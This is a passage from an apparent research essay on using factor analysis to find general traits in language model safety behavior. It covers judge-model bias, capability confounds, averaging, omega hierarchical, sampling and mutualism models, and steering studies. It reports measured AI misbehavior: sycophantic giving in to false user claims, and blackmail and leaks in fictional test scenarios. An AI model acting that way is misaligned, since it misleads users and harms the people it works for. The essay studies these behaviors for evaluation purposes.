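In psychology, shared-method variance is common variance that comes from how researchers measure rather than what they measure. Response bias is one source. A judge model can be another, even when the scores come from actual behavior.

Suppose a judge's liking for particular models accounts for 20% of the variance in each of ten otherwise unrelated scores. Any two scores then correlate at 0.20, and one factor explains 20% of the total variance.

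Judges can also let a general impression of an answer influence every separate grade, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models score 2,377 student essays and found this effect when a judge graded several qualities in one call. Grading each quality in a separate call halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters, so replacing them with people might not solve the problem.

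In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied the judge models that compare answers to difficult requests on the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. They report correlations above 0.93 for most of the grading criteria. If all the correlations were that high, a single factor would explain at least 93% of the variance. Good answers may well be good in several respects, but with correlations this high, the criteria measure little separately.

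Using several judges helps only if their preferences differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them, so a panel from one family is less independent than a panel of the same size from several families. Judges may also favor models that make the same mistakes they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family, because they accept wrong answers that match their own. Across several tests, these inflated scores could look like an ability shared by models in that family.

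A common safeguard is to keep judges from grading their own provider's models, as Contreras did. But different panels then grade different models, and some judges are much harsher than others. In Sunkavalli's study, two judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a harsh judge grades every model except those from one provider, that provider's models may score higher on every quality. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for each judge's severity before combining the grades.

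Answer length can produce a factor in a similar way. In Contreras's data, judge ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Part of that correlation is legitimate, because verbose answers tend to be long. Length becomes a problem when it influences grades for qualities such as honesty or caution. If ten graded behaviors each correlate at 0.5 with length and are otherwise unrelated, length alone produces a factor with the same size and loadings as the caution factor in the first ten-behavior example.

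Other features of style can do the same. Kriegmair and Wulff cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which a classifier identified with 97% accuracy which model wrote a text, mainly from characteristic phrases and formatting. Judges that react to such features will consistently grade models differently even if the models behave alike in the respects that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability places no limit on its validity, so consistent grades do not show that the judge is responding to the intended quality.

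Researchers can adjust for length and formatting, but this does not always explain why two measures agree. In Contreras's study, self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from judge models and only 0.18 with human ratings. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation with judge models to 0.67. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant in a single test (p = 0.04), so it is only suggestive. Even so, a researcher who compared the self-reports only with the judge models' ratings would have found support for them and missed their weak correlation with human ratings.

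### General capability

Unlike judge preferences and response bias, capability is a real property of models, but a factor that reflects it can still be mislabeled. If stronger models do better on many safety tests because they understand the instructions, a factor extracted from those tests may reflect understanding more than safety.

*Safetywashing* (2024) proposes correlating models' scores on each safety benchmark with their capability scores, which are their scores on the first principal component of several capability benchmarks. If the correlation is high, the safety benchmark may add little information beyond the capability score.

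A benchmark's correlation with general knowledge can depend on how researchers score the same answers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that models recognized as safe.

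R-Judge's official score also rewards a bias toward answering "unsafe". The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though it could not tell safe records from unsafe ones.

More capable models do not always behave better. In the same study, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer service tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. A factor analysis that included both measures could therefore produce a capability factor on which they load in opposite directions, and researchers might mistake this for a direct trade-off between usefulness and safety.

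Wang and colleagues did not claim to have found a general safety factor. Parallel analysis of five variables across 18 models retained no factors, and in a dataset that small, the first component of pure noise would typically explain more than a third of the variance. After adjusting for capability, refusal to carry out harmful agent tasks still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), though the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is stronger evidence for a tendency to refuse such requests than for a general safety factor.

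## What a small factor can predict and change

A factor that explains 9% of the total variance in a set of behaviors predicts any single behavior poorly. It can still explain nearly all the variation in the average of many behaviors, because the variation specific to each one mostly cancels out.

### The average of 100 weakly related behaviors

Suppose a researcher scores models on 100 caution behaviors that each load 0.3 on one factor and share nothing else. The factor explains 0.3² = 9% of the variance in each behavior, and therefore 9% of the total variance. Any two behaviors correlate at only 0.09.

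The researcher then adds the 100 standardized scores into a composite score. The factor moves every behavior in the same direction, so its contributions add up before squaring. The unique parts are uncorrelated, so only their variances add up:

variance from the factor = (100 × 0.3)² = 900

variance from the unique parts = 100 × 0.91 = 91

The factor therefore accounts for 900/991, or 91%, of the composite's variance, and the composite correlates with the factor at √0.91 = 0.95. The composite's reliability is also 0.91 if repeating the measurement means choosing 100 new behaviors of the same kind. Under that definition, a stable habit that affects only one behavior counts as error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same reliability when applied to behaviors instead of runs.

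The composite's correlation with a single new behavior is only 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.29.

| Behaviors in the composite | Factor's share of composite variance | Correlation with the factor | Correlation with one new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Adding behaviors improves the estimate of the factor but does not strengthen the factor's relation to any one behavior, so the last column cannot rise above 0.30. If the scores are normally distributed, a model above the median on the composite has a 59% chance of being above the median on one new behavior and an 86% chance of being above the median on a composite of 100 new behaviors. A developer choosing a model for a year of varied work would care about the 86%, while one worried about a particular action would care about the 59%.

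### The dispute over human traits

Psychologists argued for years about whether correlations near 0.30 discredit the idea of personality traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaire traits and outcomes measured in other ways. He stressed that a correlation of 0.30 accounts for less than 10% of the variance. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, writes that the book triggered the debate and that the phrase perhaps helped shift psychologists' attention from statistical significance to effect size. Direct observation had given even lower correlations. In his later review, *Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel recalls that the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found an average correlation of about 0.14 across situations in daily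 records of behavior.

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that researchers should predict averages. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) reports his finding that people's average behavior over 14 days predicted their average over another 14 days with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. This is consistent with Mischel's numbers, because if every pair of days correlates equally, Epstein's results imply correlations of only 0.22 to 0.39 between single days.

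Diener and Larsen (1984) examined both levels in the same people in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches that went off at two random times a day, and each time they recorded how they felt and what they were doing, for a total of 3,512 reports. The table shows how strongly students' responses while talking with others correlated with their responses while alone. Diener and Larsen corrected the correlations between averages for measurement noise and estimated the single-occasion values from them.

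| Response | Averages over about 20 occasions | Single occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Negative feelings | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Positive feelings | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Productivity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Sociability | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Averaging raised the correlation for positive feelings from 0.10 to 0.72 but barely raised the one for sociability. Averaging can only reveal consistency that already exists, and students who felt more sociable than others in company felt hardly more sociable than others when alone. Twenty occasions in each setting were enough to show this.

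These correlations come from self-reports, so response bias could have inflated them. Diener and Larsen checked this by measuring how each student used the rating scale and how much the student wanted to make a good impression. Adjusting for both lowered the correlation between positive feelings in the first three weeks and the last three weeks only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76.

Diener and Larsen also warn that a correlation may be large only because it uses scores averaged over more observations. A safety score based on 300 prompts will usually correlate more strongly with other scores than one based on 30, even if both measure the same weak tendency. Researchers comparing two such correlations should first estimate what each would be with the same number of prompts.

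### Batting skill and rare failures

In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), Robert Abelson asked how much of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit comes from differences in skill between players. The calculation needs only the average success rate, μ, and the standard deviation of true success rates, σ:

share of variance due to skill = σ² / [μ(1 − μ)]

If batting averages have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025, batting skill explains 0.3% of the variance in whether a player gets a hit in a single at-bat. Abelson asked psychologists at Yale who knew both baseball and statistics to estimate this percentage, and the median of their 61 guesses was 25%.

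The result of a single attempt is mostly luck, but luck averages out over many attempts. Funder and Ozer put a typical player's season at about 550 attempts. If the attempts are independent, skill accounts for about 64% of the variance in season averages.

In a 1986 draft reply to Abelson, the biostatistician James Hanley attributed the apparent paradox to each attempt having only two possible outcomes. Someone who knows that a player succeeds 27% of the time still can't know whether the next attempt will succeed. The same applies to whether a model refuses a single request.

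The percentage of variance explained is especially misleading for rare failures. Suppose one model deletes a user's files in 1 of 1,000 runs and another in 1 of 10,000. The choice of model explains about 0.04% of the variance in whether a given run ends in deletion. Over a million runs each, the first model would cause about 1,000 deletions and the second about 100.

Funder and Ozer object to squaring correlations to judge the size of an effect. They borrow an example in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel explains 20% of the variance in winnings and the dime 80%, although a dime is worth only twice as much. Their correlations with winnings, 0.45 and 0.89, match the two-to-one ratio in value. Squaring is still useful for dividing variance among uncorrelated factors, because their shares can be added, unlike their correlations. But a factor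 that explains 36% of the variance has typical loadings only twice as high as those of a factor that explains 9%.

Funder and Ozer suggest that psychologists treat a reliably estimated correlation of 0.05 as very small for single events but possibly important over time, 0.20 as medium, and 0.30 as large. They also recalculated the results of several famous experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and found effects equivalent to correlations of 0.36 to 0.42. Situations therefore did not predict single acts much better than traits did.

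Small effects become important only if they accumulate, a condition Abelson set. Funder and Ozer give examples of effects that do not, such as when people stop responding to something they encounter repeatedly. Primbs and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, worry that researchers could use accumulation to justify any small effect, so they ask for evidence of it or at least a falsifiable argument. For a language model, the case for accumulation is strong when the model handles millions of similar requests and each mistake adds to the harm. It is weaker when users notice the problem and change how they use the model.

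### What averaging hides

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that averages reveal stable differences between people but object to treating everything else as error. They compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather.

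Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp, where researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how children behaved in five situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult, and compared each child with the average for that situation. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when warned by an adult, but less so when another child approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way.

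Each child's pattern in one half of the observations was compared with the pattern in the other half. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If the patterns were noise, these averages would be close to zero. In the terms used earlier for language models, the patterns are person-by-situation interactions, and averaging over many situations shrinks them toward zero.

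*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two language models. In its test conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user insists. Among the answers that clearly gave in or held firm, Gemma-3-12B-IT gave in 74% of the time on facts and 26% on opinions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in 34% of the time on facts and 44% on opinions. Averaging the two rates makes Gemma the more sycophantic model, at 50% compared with 39%, even though Llama gave in more often on opinions.

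The problem is worse for a dangerous behavior that appears in only one situation. In the 100-behavior example, a model that scores five standard deviations worse than average on one behavior loses only 0.16 standard deviations on the composite. The test may also miss the behavior, because a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. Most models would then score zero, and a researcher who removes behaviors that do not distinguish models would drop this one before the analysis.

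Funder replies that situation-specific patterns are much less stable than general tendencies. In one analysis of human behavior, stability was about 0.80 for general tendencies and about 0.30 for the patterns. Part of this gap is due to noise, which makes up more of the patterns because they are what remains after subtracting the average. Researchers can reduce this noise more easily with language models than with children, because they can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times.

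Funder also argues that narrow traits explain little. Calling someone "dominant in business meetings" because that person dominates business meetings adds nothing. This is a good objection to using narrow traits in a theory of personality, but knowing that a model deletes backups whenever a disk is full is useful to a developer even without an explanation. A composite score is useful for comparing general tendencies, but each severe failure needs its own test.

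### Omega hierarchical

In the 100-behavior example, one factor produced all the correlations. Real behaviors may also form groups, such as refusals, warnings and requests for confirmation, each with its own group factor. Omega hierarchical, or ω_h, is the share of a composite score's variance that comes from a general factor common to all the behaviors. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues, in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable* (2006), give the formula:

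ω_h = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the composite score

With one factor and loadings of 0.3, ω_h is 900/991 = 0.91, and Cronbach's alpha is also 0.91. But alpha depends only on the number of behaviors and their average correlation, so it can be just as high without a general factor.

Suppose the 100 behaviors instead form four unrelated groups of 25. Behaviors correlate at 0.37 within a group and at zero between groups. The average correlation and alpha are again 0.09 and 0.91, but ω_h is zero. The table also includes a battery in which every behavior loads 0.3 on a general factor and 0.5 on one of four group factors.

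| Structure of the 100 behaviors | General factor's share of total variance | Alpha | ω_h | Correlation of composite with a new behavior outside the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General factor only | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Four unrelated groups | 0% | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| General factor and four groups | 9% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The last column assumes that, where there is a general factor, the new behavior loads 0.3 on it. With four unrelated groups, the composite still correlates at 0.29 with a new behavior from one of those groups. If a researcher tested only additional refusals and warnings, the composite would therefore predict them as well as if there were a general factor. The researcher would have to test a different kind of caution to find the difference.

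Zinbarg and colleagues point out that when a composite has a high alpha and a low ω_h, two models with the same score may have opposite profiles. One may refuse often and rarely ask for confirmation, while the other does the reverse. If the score predicts an outcome, it is also unclear which group of behaviors is responsible. In such cases, they recommend scoring each group separately.

In their simulations of data with four groups and no general factor, alpha averaged 0.53 with 12 items and 0.69 with 20. Estimates based on the first principal component were also too high. They averaged about 0.91 when a weak general factor gave a true ω_h of 0.34.

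Better methods estimate the group factors first and then use the correlations among them to estimate a general factor. The two exploratory versions of this approach were almost unbiased when averaged over all the simulations. They still gave values of 0.08 to 0.10 when there was no general factor, so an estimate near 0.1 is not evidence that a general factor exists. The simulated samples had 100 or 200 cases, so estimates from studies with 25 models are likely to be less accurate.

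A high ω_h does not mean that the general factor strongly affects any one behavior. In the example, ω_h reaches 0.91 with loadings of 0.3, but it would be only 0.50 with ten such behaviors. To assess whether a test measures one thing, *unidim* proposes an index that depends less on the number of items. Researchers can also report ω_h alongside the number of behaviors and the average loading.

### Variance and causal influence

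A factor that explains little variance can still have a large causal effect, because variance measures how much something differs in the data, not what would happen if someone changed it. Suppose a model's tendency to give in to users depends only on its activations along one direction. If those activations have a variance of 1 and the activations along all other directions have a combined variance of 999, the only direction that affects this tendency accounts for 0.1% of the activation variance.

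Baez and colleagues collected activations from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separated the two groups. In the final layer, this direction accounted for 0.1% of the activation variance in Gemma and 84.7% in Llama. It separated the two kinds of answers cleanly in both models, with a wider margin in Gemma.

Baez and colleagues never changed Gemma's activations along the direction with 0.1% of the variance, so their results do not show that this direction controls the model's sycophancy. They steered the models with different vectors, which they calculated by subtracting the average activations for non-sycophantic answers from those for sycophantic ones. They applied these vectors in earlier layers, at layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama, and do not report how much variance the vectors account for.

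| Steering vector and target | Largest change in sycophancy rate, Gemma | Largest change in sycophancy rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Factual vector, factual sycophancy | 68 points | 22 points |
| Opinion vector, opinion sycophancy | 80 points | 59 points |
| Vector from the other type, factual sycophancy | 64 points | 11 points |
| Vector from the other type, opinion sycophancy | 82 points | 19 points |

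The steering vectors changed behavior. In Gemma, a vector from one type of sycophancy worked about as well on the other type, and the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and vectors worked much less well on the other type. Two separate vectors lowered Llama's rate of giving in on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector. These interventions are better evidence than either percentage of variance about whether the two behaviors share a cause.

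The clean separation should also be interpreted with some caution, because each answer has several thousand activation values and there were at most 2,000 answers per model. With so many dimensions, discriminant analysis can separate even randomly labeled answers unless the researcher constrains it. Linear classifiers tested on new examples give firmer evidence. They ranked a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one 93% to 98% of the time in Gemma and 91% to 92% in Llama. But a classifier given only the words of the answers reached 91% to 97% for Gemma and 84% to 88% for Llama, so the activations may partly reflect phrases such as "You are absolutely right".

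The 0.1% and 84.7% figures are not comparable to the 9% in the 100-behavior example, because activation variance describes differences within one model, as in the persona study by Lu and colleagues. Variance between models does not measure causal influence either. If every developer trained its models to resist pressure equally well, a factor for resisting pressure would explain almost none of the variance between models, even though the training could still be the main reason they resist.

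The percentage of variance a factor explains doesn't limit what an intervention could achieve. If the factor in the 100-behavior example is a real common cause, moving a model up by one standard deviation on it would raise each behavior by 0.3 standard deviations and the composite by 0.95. Training could also move a model much further than existing models differ from one another. But if the correlations arose in some other way, training one behavior might leave the other 99 unchanged. Researchers can find out which is the case only by changing one behavior and measuring the others.

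## What kinds of structure produce a low percentage

If one factor explains 9% of the total variance in a set of behaviors, and repeated tests show that little of the rest is noise, the models may simply have many separate habits. Or they may share a stronger tendency than the 9% suggests, obscured by the researcher's choice of situations, models or scales. Further data would look different under each explanation.

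### Why a factor can miss reliable differences

A researcher can test whether behaviors are separate habits by writing a second set of requests for each one. If they are separate, a model's two scores for asking before deleting files should agree closely, while either score should correlate only weakly with refusals or warnings. But whether a habit counts as specific depends on which other behaviors are measured. Adding four more behaviors that involve files could turn variance specific to one behavior into a group factor shared by five.

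Tendencies can also depend on the situation. Suppose caution in conversation and caution in agent tasks are unrelated, and each accounts for half of the variance in behaviors from its own setting. If five behaviors come from conversations and five from agent tasks, each factor explains only 25% of the total variance. Measuring all ten behaviors in both settings would reveal this dependence, because the behaviors would correlate at 0.5 within each setting and at zero between settings.

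Sampling very similar models also lowers the percentage. Suppose every score loads 0.7 on a factor in a diverse sample, so the factor explains 49% of the total variance. If the factor's standard deviation is half as large among newer models but the variance specific to each score is unchanged, the factor's share falls to 19%. A given change in the factor still changes each unstandardized score by the same amount, so adding more varied models should raise the percentage without changing these slopes. The added models should cover the whole range, since one or two extreme models can create a factor alone.

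Related models can cluster into families. If six families have unrelated behavior profiles and the models within each family behave alike, the differences between families span five dimensions. With many behaviors, each dimension explains about 20% of the variance. Patterns within and between families can also cancel out. If refusals and warnings correlate at 0.5 within families but at −0.5 across family averages, and half of the variance in each behavior lies within families, the overall correlation is zero. Researchers can find both patterns by analyzing the family averages separately from each model's deviation from its family's average.

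Factor models also assume that each behavior changes linearly with the factor. Suppose caution is normally distributed and only the least cautious 5% of models delete backups. Caution then determines whether a model deletes backups, but it explains only 22% of the variance. If a behavior is most common at medium levels of caution and equally rare at both extremes, its linear correlation with caution is zero. Plotting each behavior against a factor score estimated from the other behaviors may show such a step or curve.

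Models can also differ in how their behavior changes with the same variable. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared how often models adopted a wrong answer under pressure from a user or a group with how confident they were. Confidence was defined as the probability a model assigned to the right answer minus the probability it assigned to the wrong one. InternLM3-8B often gave in when unsure, but almost never when its confidence exceeded 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance fell more gradually as its confidence rose, and it still gave in to users about 20% of the time at a confidence of 0.8. Which model appears more compliant could therefore depend on the difficulty of the questions.

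### Thomson's sampling model

Even if a single factor accounts for every correlation, it may not be a common cause. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Godfrey Thomson used dice to make this point against Spearman's theory of general intelligence. He treated the total of a set of dice as a score on a mental test. Two tests correlated because some dice counted toward both.

Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice, of which 109 counted toward one test each and 36 counted toward several, but at most five. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set of tests with a true general factor. Thomson estimated that distinguishing the two sets would take more than 1,000 people. Thomson and some students then threw the dice 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

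Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately. In Thomson's later version, each test draws its elements at random. Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements, such as small skills or habits, that vary equally among models, and each behavior is the sum of 300 of them:

- Two behaviors share 0.3 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 90 elements on average.
- Their expected correlation is 90/300 = 0.30.
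- A single factor with loadings of √0.30 = 0.55 reproduces the expected correlations and explains 30% of the total variance.

With ten behaviors, the chance that a given element contributes to all of them is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. There is almost certainly no element common to all ten, but the data look as if there were one. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if two behaviors draw on different proportions of the elements, p_j and p_k, their expected correlation is √(p_j p_k). A factor that explains 9% of the variance would therefore arise if each behavior drew on 9% of the elements.

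In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi simulated 1,000 people whose scores on 11 tests depended on 2,766 independent abilities. One factor explained 48% of the variance, and a standard test of fit did not reject the one-factor model. Over 1,000 repetitions with new combinations of abilities, one factor explained an average of 29% of the variance.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's elements are general ability cut into pieces, because the model assumes that any of them can contribute to any test. This is a fair point about the word "general", but the two accounts still differ in practice for a developer, because changing one element would slightly affect about three in ten behaviors, while changing a common cause would affect all of them.

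The sampling model also predicts that behaviors drawing on more elements have higher loadings. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against this model partly because some very narrow mental tests load highly on the general factor. They also noted that brain damage can impair one ability while leaving others intact. Researchers could test for similar patterns in language models by comparing the loadings of broad and narrow behaviors, or by disabling parts of a model and measuring which behaviors change.

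Thomson claimed only to have shown that Spearman's calculations could not establish general ability, not to have disproved it. His conclusion still holds for correlations. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of Spearman's and Thomson's models and finds them statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

### Mutualism and networks

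Behaviors can also correlate because they affect one another. In the mutualism model of van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, 2006), mental abilities start out low and unrelated, and each one helps the others grow. For example, a larger vocabulary may help a child reason, and better reasoning may help the child learn words.

The growth of ability i follows the equation

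dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

Here x_i is the current level of the ability, a_i is its growth rate, and K_i is the level it would reach alone. M_ij is the strength of the help it receives from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Setting the growth to zero gives the final level:

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

A person with an unusually high K for one ability therefore ends up slightly better at the others too. If the K values are independent and equally variable, and all the M values are equal and positive, every pair of abilities has the same positive correlation, so one factor with equal loadings fits the data perfectly.

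Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent K values and M values of 0.05. The abilities correlated at close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. Weaker interactions produce a weaker factor. By the same equation, ten abilities with M values of 0.03 would correlate at 0.09, as would ten behaviors that each load 0.3 on a common cause.

For language models, the equivalent would be training in which learning one behavior makes another easier to learn. Researchers could look for this in two ways:

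- Training one behavior should improve the others. In the example with ten abilities, raising one by a standard deviation raises each of the others by about 0.04 standard deviations. If the correlations came only from a common cause, a change confined to one behavior would leave the others alone.
- Correlations should grow during training, because the abilities start out unrelated. Testing many models at several stages of training could show whether they do.

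Researchers dispute whether the prediction about growth holds for people. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argues that the general factor is already stable at age three, too early for mutualism to have created it. Van der Maas and Kan reject his premise.

Mutualism is one kind of network model, in which direct links between behaviors replace the common factor. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a network fitted data from the WAIS-III, an intelligence test for adults, better than the factor models they considered. But they had removed links that were not statistically significant, which gave the network an advantage if they used the same data to choose the links and compare the models.

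Networks can also produce clusters. In the Ising model, each node is either on or off and tends to match the nodes linked to it. Total scores vary smoothly when the links are weak, as they would with an ordinary factor, but when the links are strong, nearly all the nodes switch together and the scores form two groups. A weak factor and a sharp division into types can therefore come from the same kind of mechanism.

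### Two different factors from the same data

Even if a researcher knows the loadings exactly and has tested an unlimited number of language models, infinitely many sets of factor scores fit the factor model equally well, as Waller (2023) explains in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*.

Louis Guttman worked out in 1955 how different these sets can be. Let R² be the share of the factor's variance that the measured behaviors can predict. Each factor score is then the sum of two parts: a prediction from the behaviors, with variance R², and a remainder with variance 1 − R² that is unrelated to any of them. Reversing the sign of every remainder gives another set of scores with the same variance and the same loadings. The correlation between the two sets is

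R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

No two valid sets can have a lower correlation. If p behaviors all have the same loading λ, then R² = pλ²/[1 + (p − 1)λ²], which is also the factor's share of the variance in a composite score.

| Behaviors | Loading | R² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
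| 100 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

If ten behaviors each load 0.3 on a factor, two researchers could attribute the correlations to two unrelated variables, such as caution and sensitivity to the wording of instructions, and the data would be consistent with both. With 100 such behaviors, any two variables that fit the data must correlate at 0.82 or more. However, the researchers would have to agree on which 90 behaviors to add, and they might choose different ones because they have different ideas about the factor.

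Guttman's minimum is a worst case. A developer who only wants to predict behavior can avoid the problem by using a composite score, which has one definite value for each model. The problem is more serious for a researcher who claims to have discovered a particular hidden property.

### Factors as causes and as summaries

Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) describe the realist view of measurement held by Denny Borsboom and colleagues, in which a test validly measures an attribute only if variation in that attribute causes variation in the test results. A set of mediocre thermometers meets this standard because temperature affects all their readings. This also makes the readings correlate, and averaging enough of them gives an accurate temperature.

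The realist view gives researchers a reason to expect a factor to predict behaviors they haven't yet measured. It also explains why behaviors should be uncorrelated among models with the same position on the factor, which the factor model otherwise assumes. A low percentage is no objection to realism, because behaviors can respond to a real cause even if they measure it poorly, as a poor thermometer still responds to temperature. But a realist needs to say what the cause is and how it affects behavior. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that a century of research on general intelligence has produced no agreement on either point.

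Other researchers treat factors as summaries. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi reduces ten attributes of cars, such as price, weight and horsepower, to two factors that together explain 83% of the variance. The larger factor mainly distinguishes big cars from small ones. The two factors are useful as a description but fail as an explanation, because they do not account for all the correlations among the attributes. Language models, like cars, are designed products, so decisions their developers make together could produce patterns in their behavior without any single property inside the models causing them.

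Neither Thomson's model nor mutualism could undermine the summary view. But a low percentage is a greater problem for a factor treated as a summary than for one treated as a cause, because a summary is meant to preserve information. This does not apply if the researcher only needs to summarize averages over many behaviors.

Further data can count against a causal interpretation, and *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2024) discusses tests that can reject it. Suppose additional safety training affects behaviors only by changing a model's caution. It should then affect a behavior with a loading of 0.6 twice as much as one with a loading of 0.3, in standardized units. If it changes one behavior a lot and another with a similar loading not at all, the training does not act only through caution. Failing such a test would show that the simple causal account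 is wrong, though passing it would not prove that caution is the cause.

### Sycophancy across models and within them

Research on sycophancy shows why correlations across models and experiments within models can give different answers. Zhang and Chen tested how often 15 models gave in to a user's wrong answer, which they call sycophancy, and to a wrong answer shared by three other agents, which they call conformity. The two rates had a correlation of 0.56, so they shared 31% of their variance. If a single factor with equal loadings produced this correlation, it would explain 56% of the total variance in the two rates.

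With 15 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.83, so the shared variance could be from almost nothing to 69%. The uncertainty is probably greater than this because the sample includes related models. A one-factor model also can't be tested with only two behaviors, because whatever the correlation between them, some pair of loadings will reproduce it.

Zhang and Chen also examined activations in three models and concluded that user pressure and group pressure act through a shared "compliance subspace". In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of pressure shifted activations in similar directions. In InternLM3-8B, however, user pressure shifted them mainly along the first principal component and group pressure mainly along the second, which only weakly supports a shared mechanism. Even the similar shifts might arise partly because both kinds of prompt present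 the model with a wrong answer.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues tested whether they could change three related behaviors separately: agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise of the user. For each behavior, they calculated a steering vector from average activations, much as Baez and colleagues did, and added it to the activations or subtracted it while the model answered. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points, averaged over the model's layers.

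| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

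These results are better evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A vector that made it agree with everything would therefore have looked selective, because only its agreement with false claims could increase. On a harder set of questions without this limitation, steering one kind of agreement still affected that kind 4.5 or 2.9 times as much as any other behavior, depending on the vector. The evidence on praise has a different weakness, because the researchers created the examples by adding compliments to answers.

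Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single vector can change several sycophantic behaviors even if they have no common mechanism, because a vector calculated from a mixture of behaviors can overlap with the separate direction for each one. Earlier researchers had changed several of these behaviors at once with one vector, but that result doesn't establish a common cause.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they cover different behaviors. Conformity and sycophancy, as Zhang and Chen define them, both involve accepting a wrong answer, whereas praise does not. Behaviors that researchers can steer separately within a model can also correlate across models. If developers who train their models not to flatter users also train them not to give in to false claims, the two behaviors will decrease together even if each depends on a different part of the model.

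## Is there a general alignment factor?

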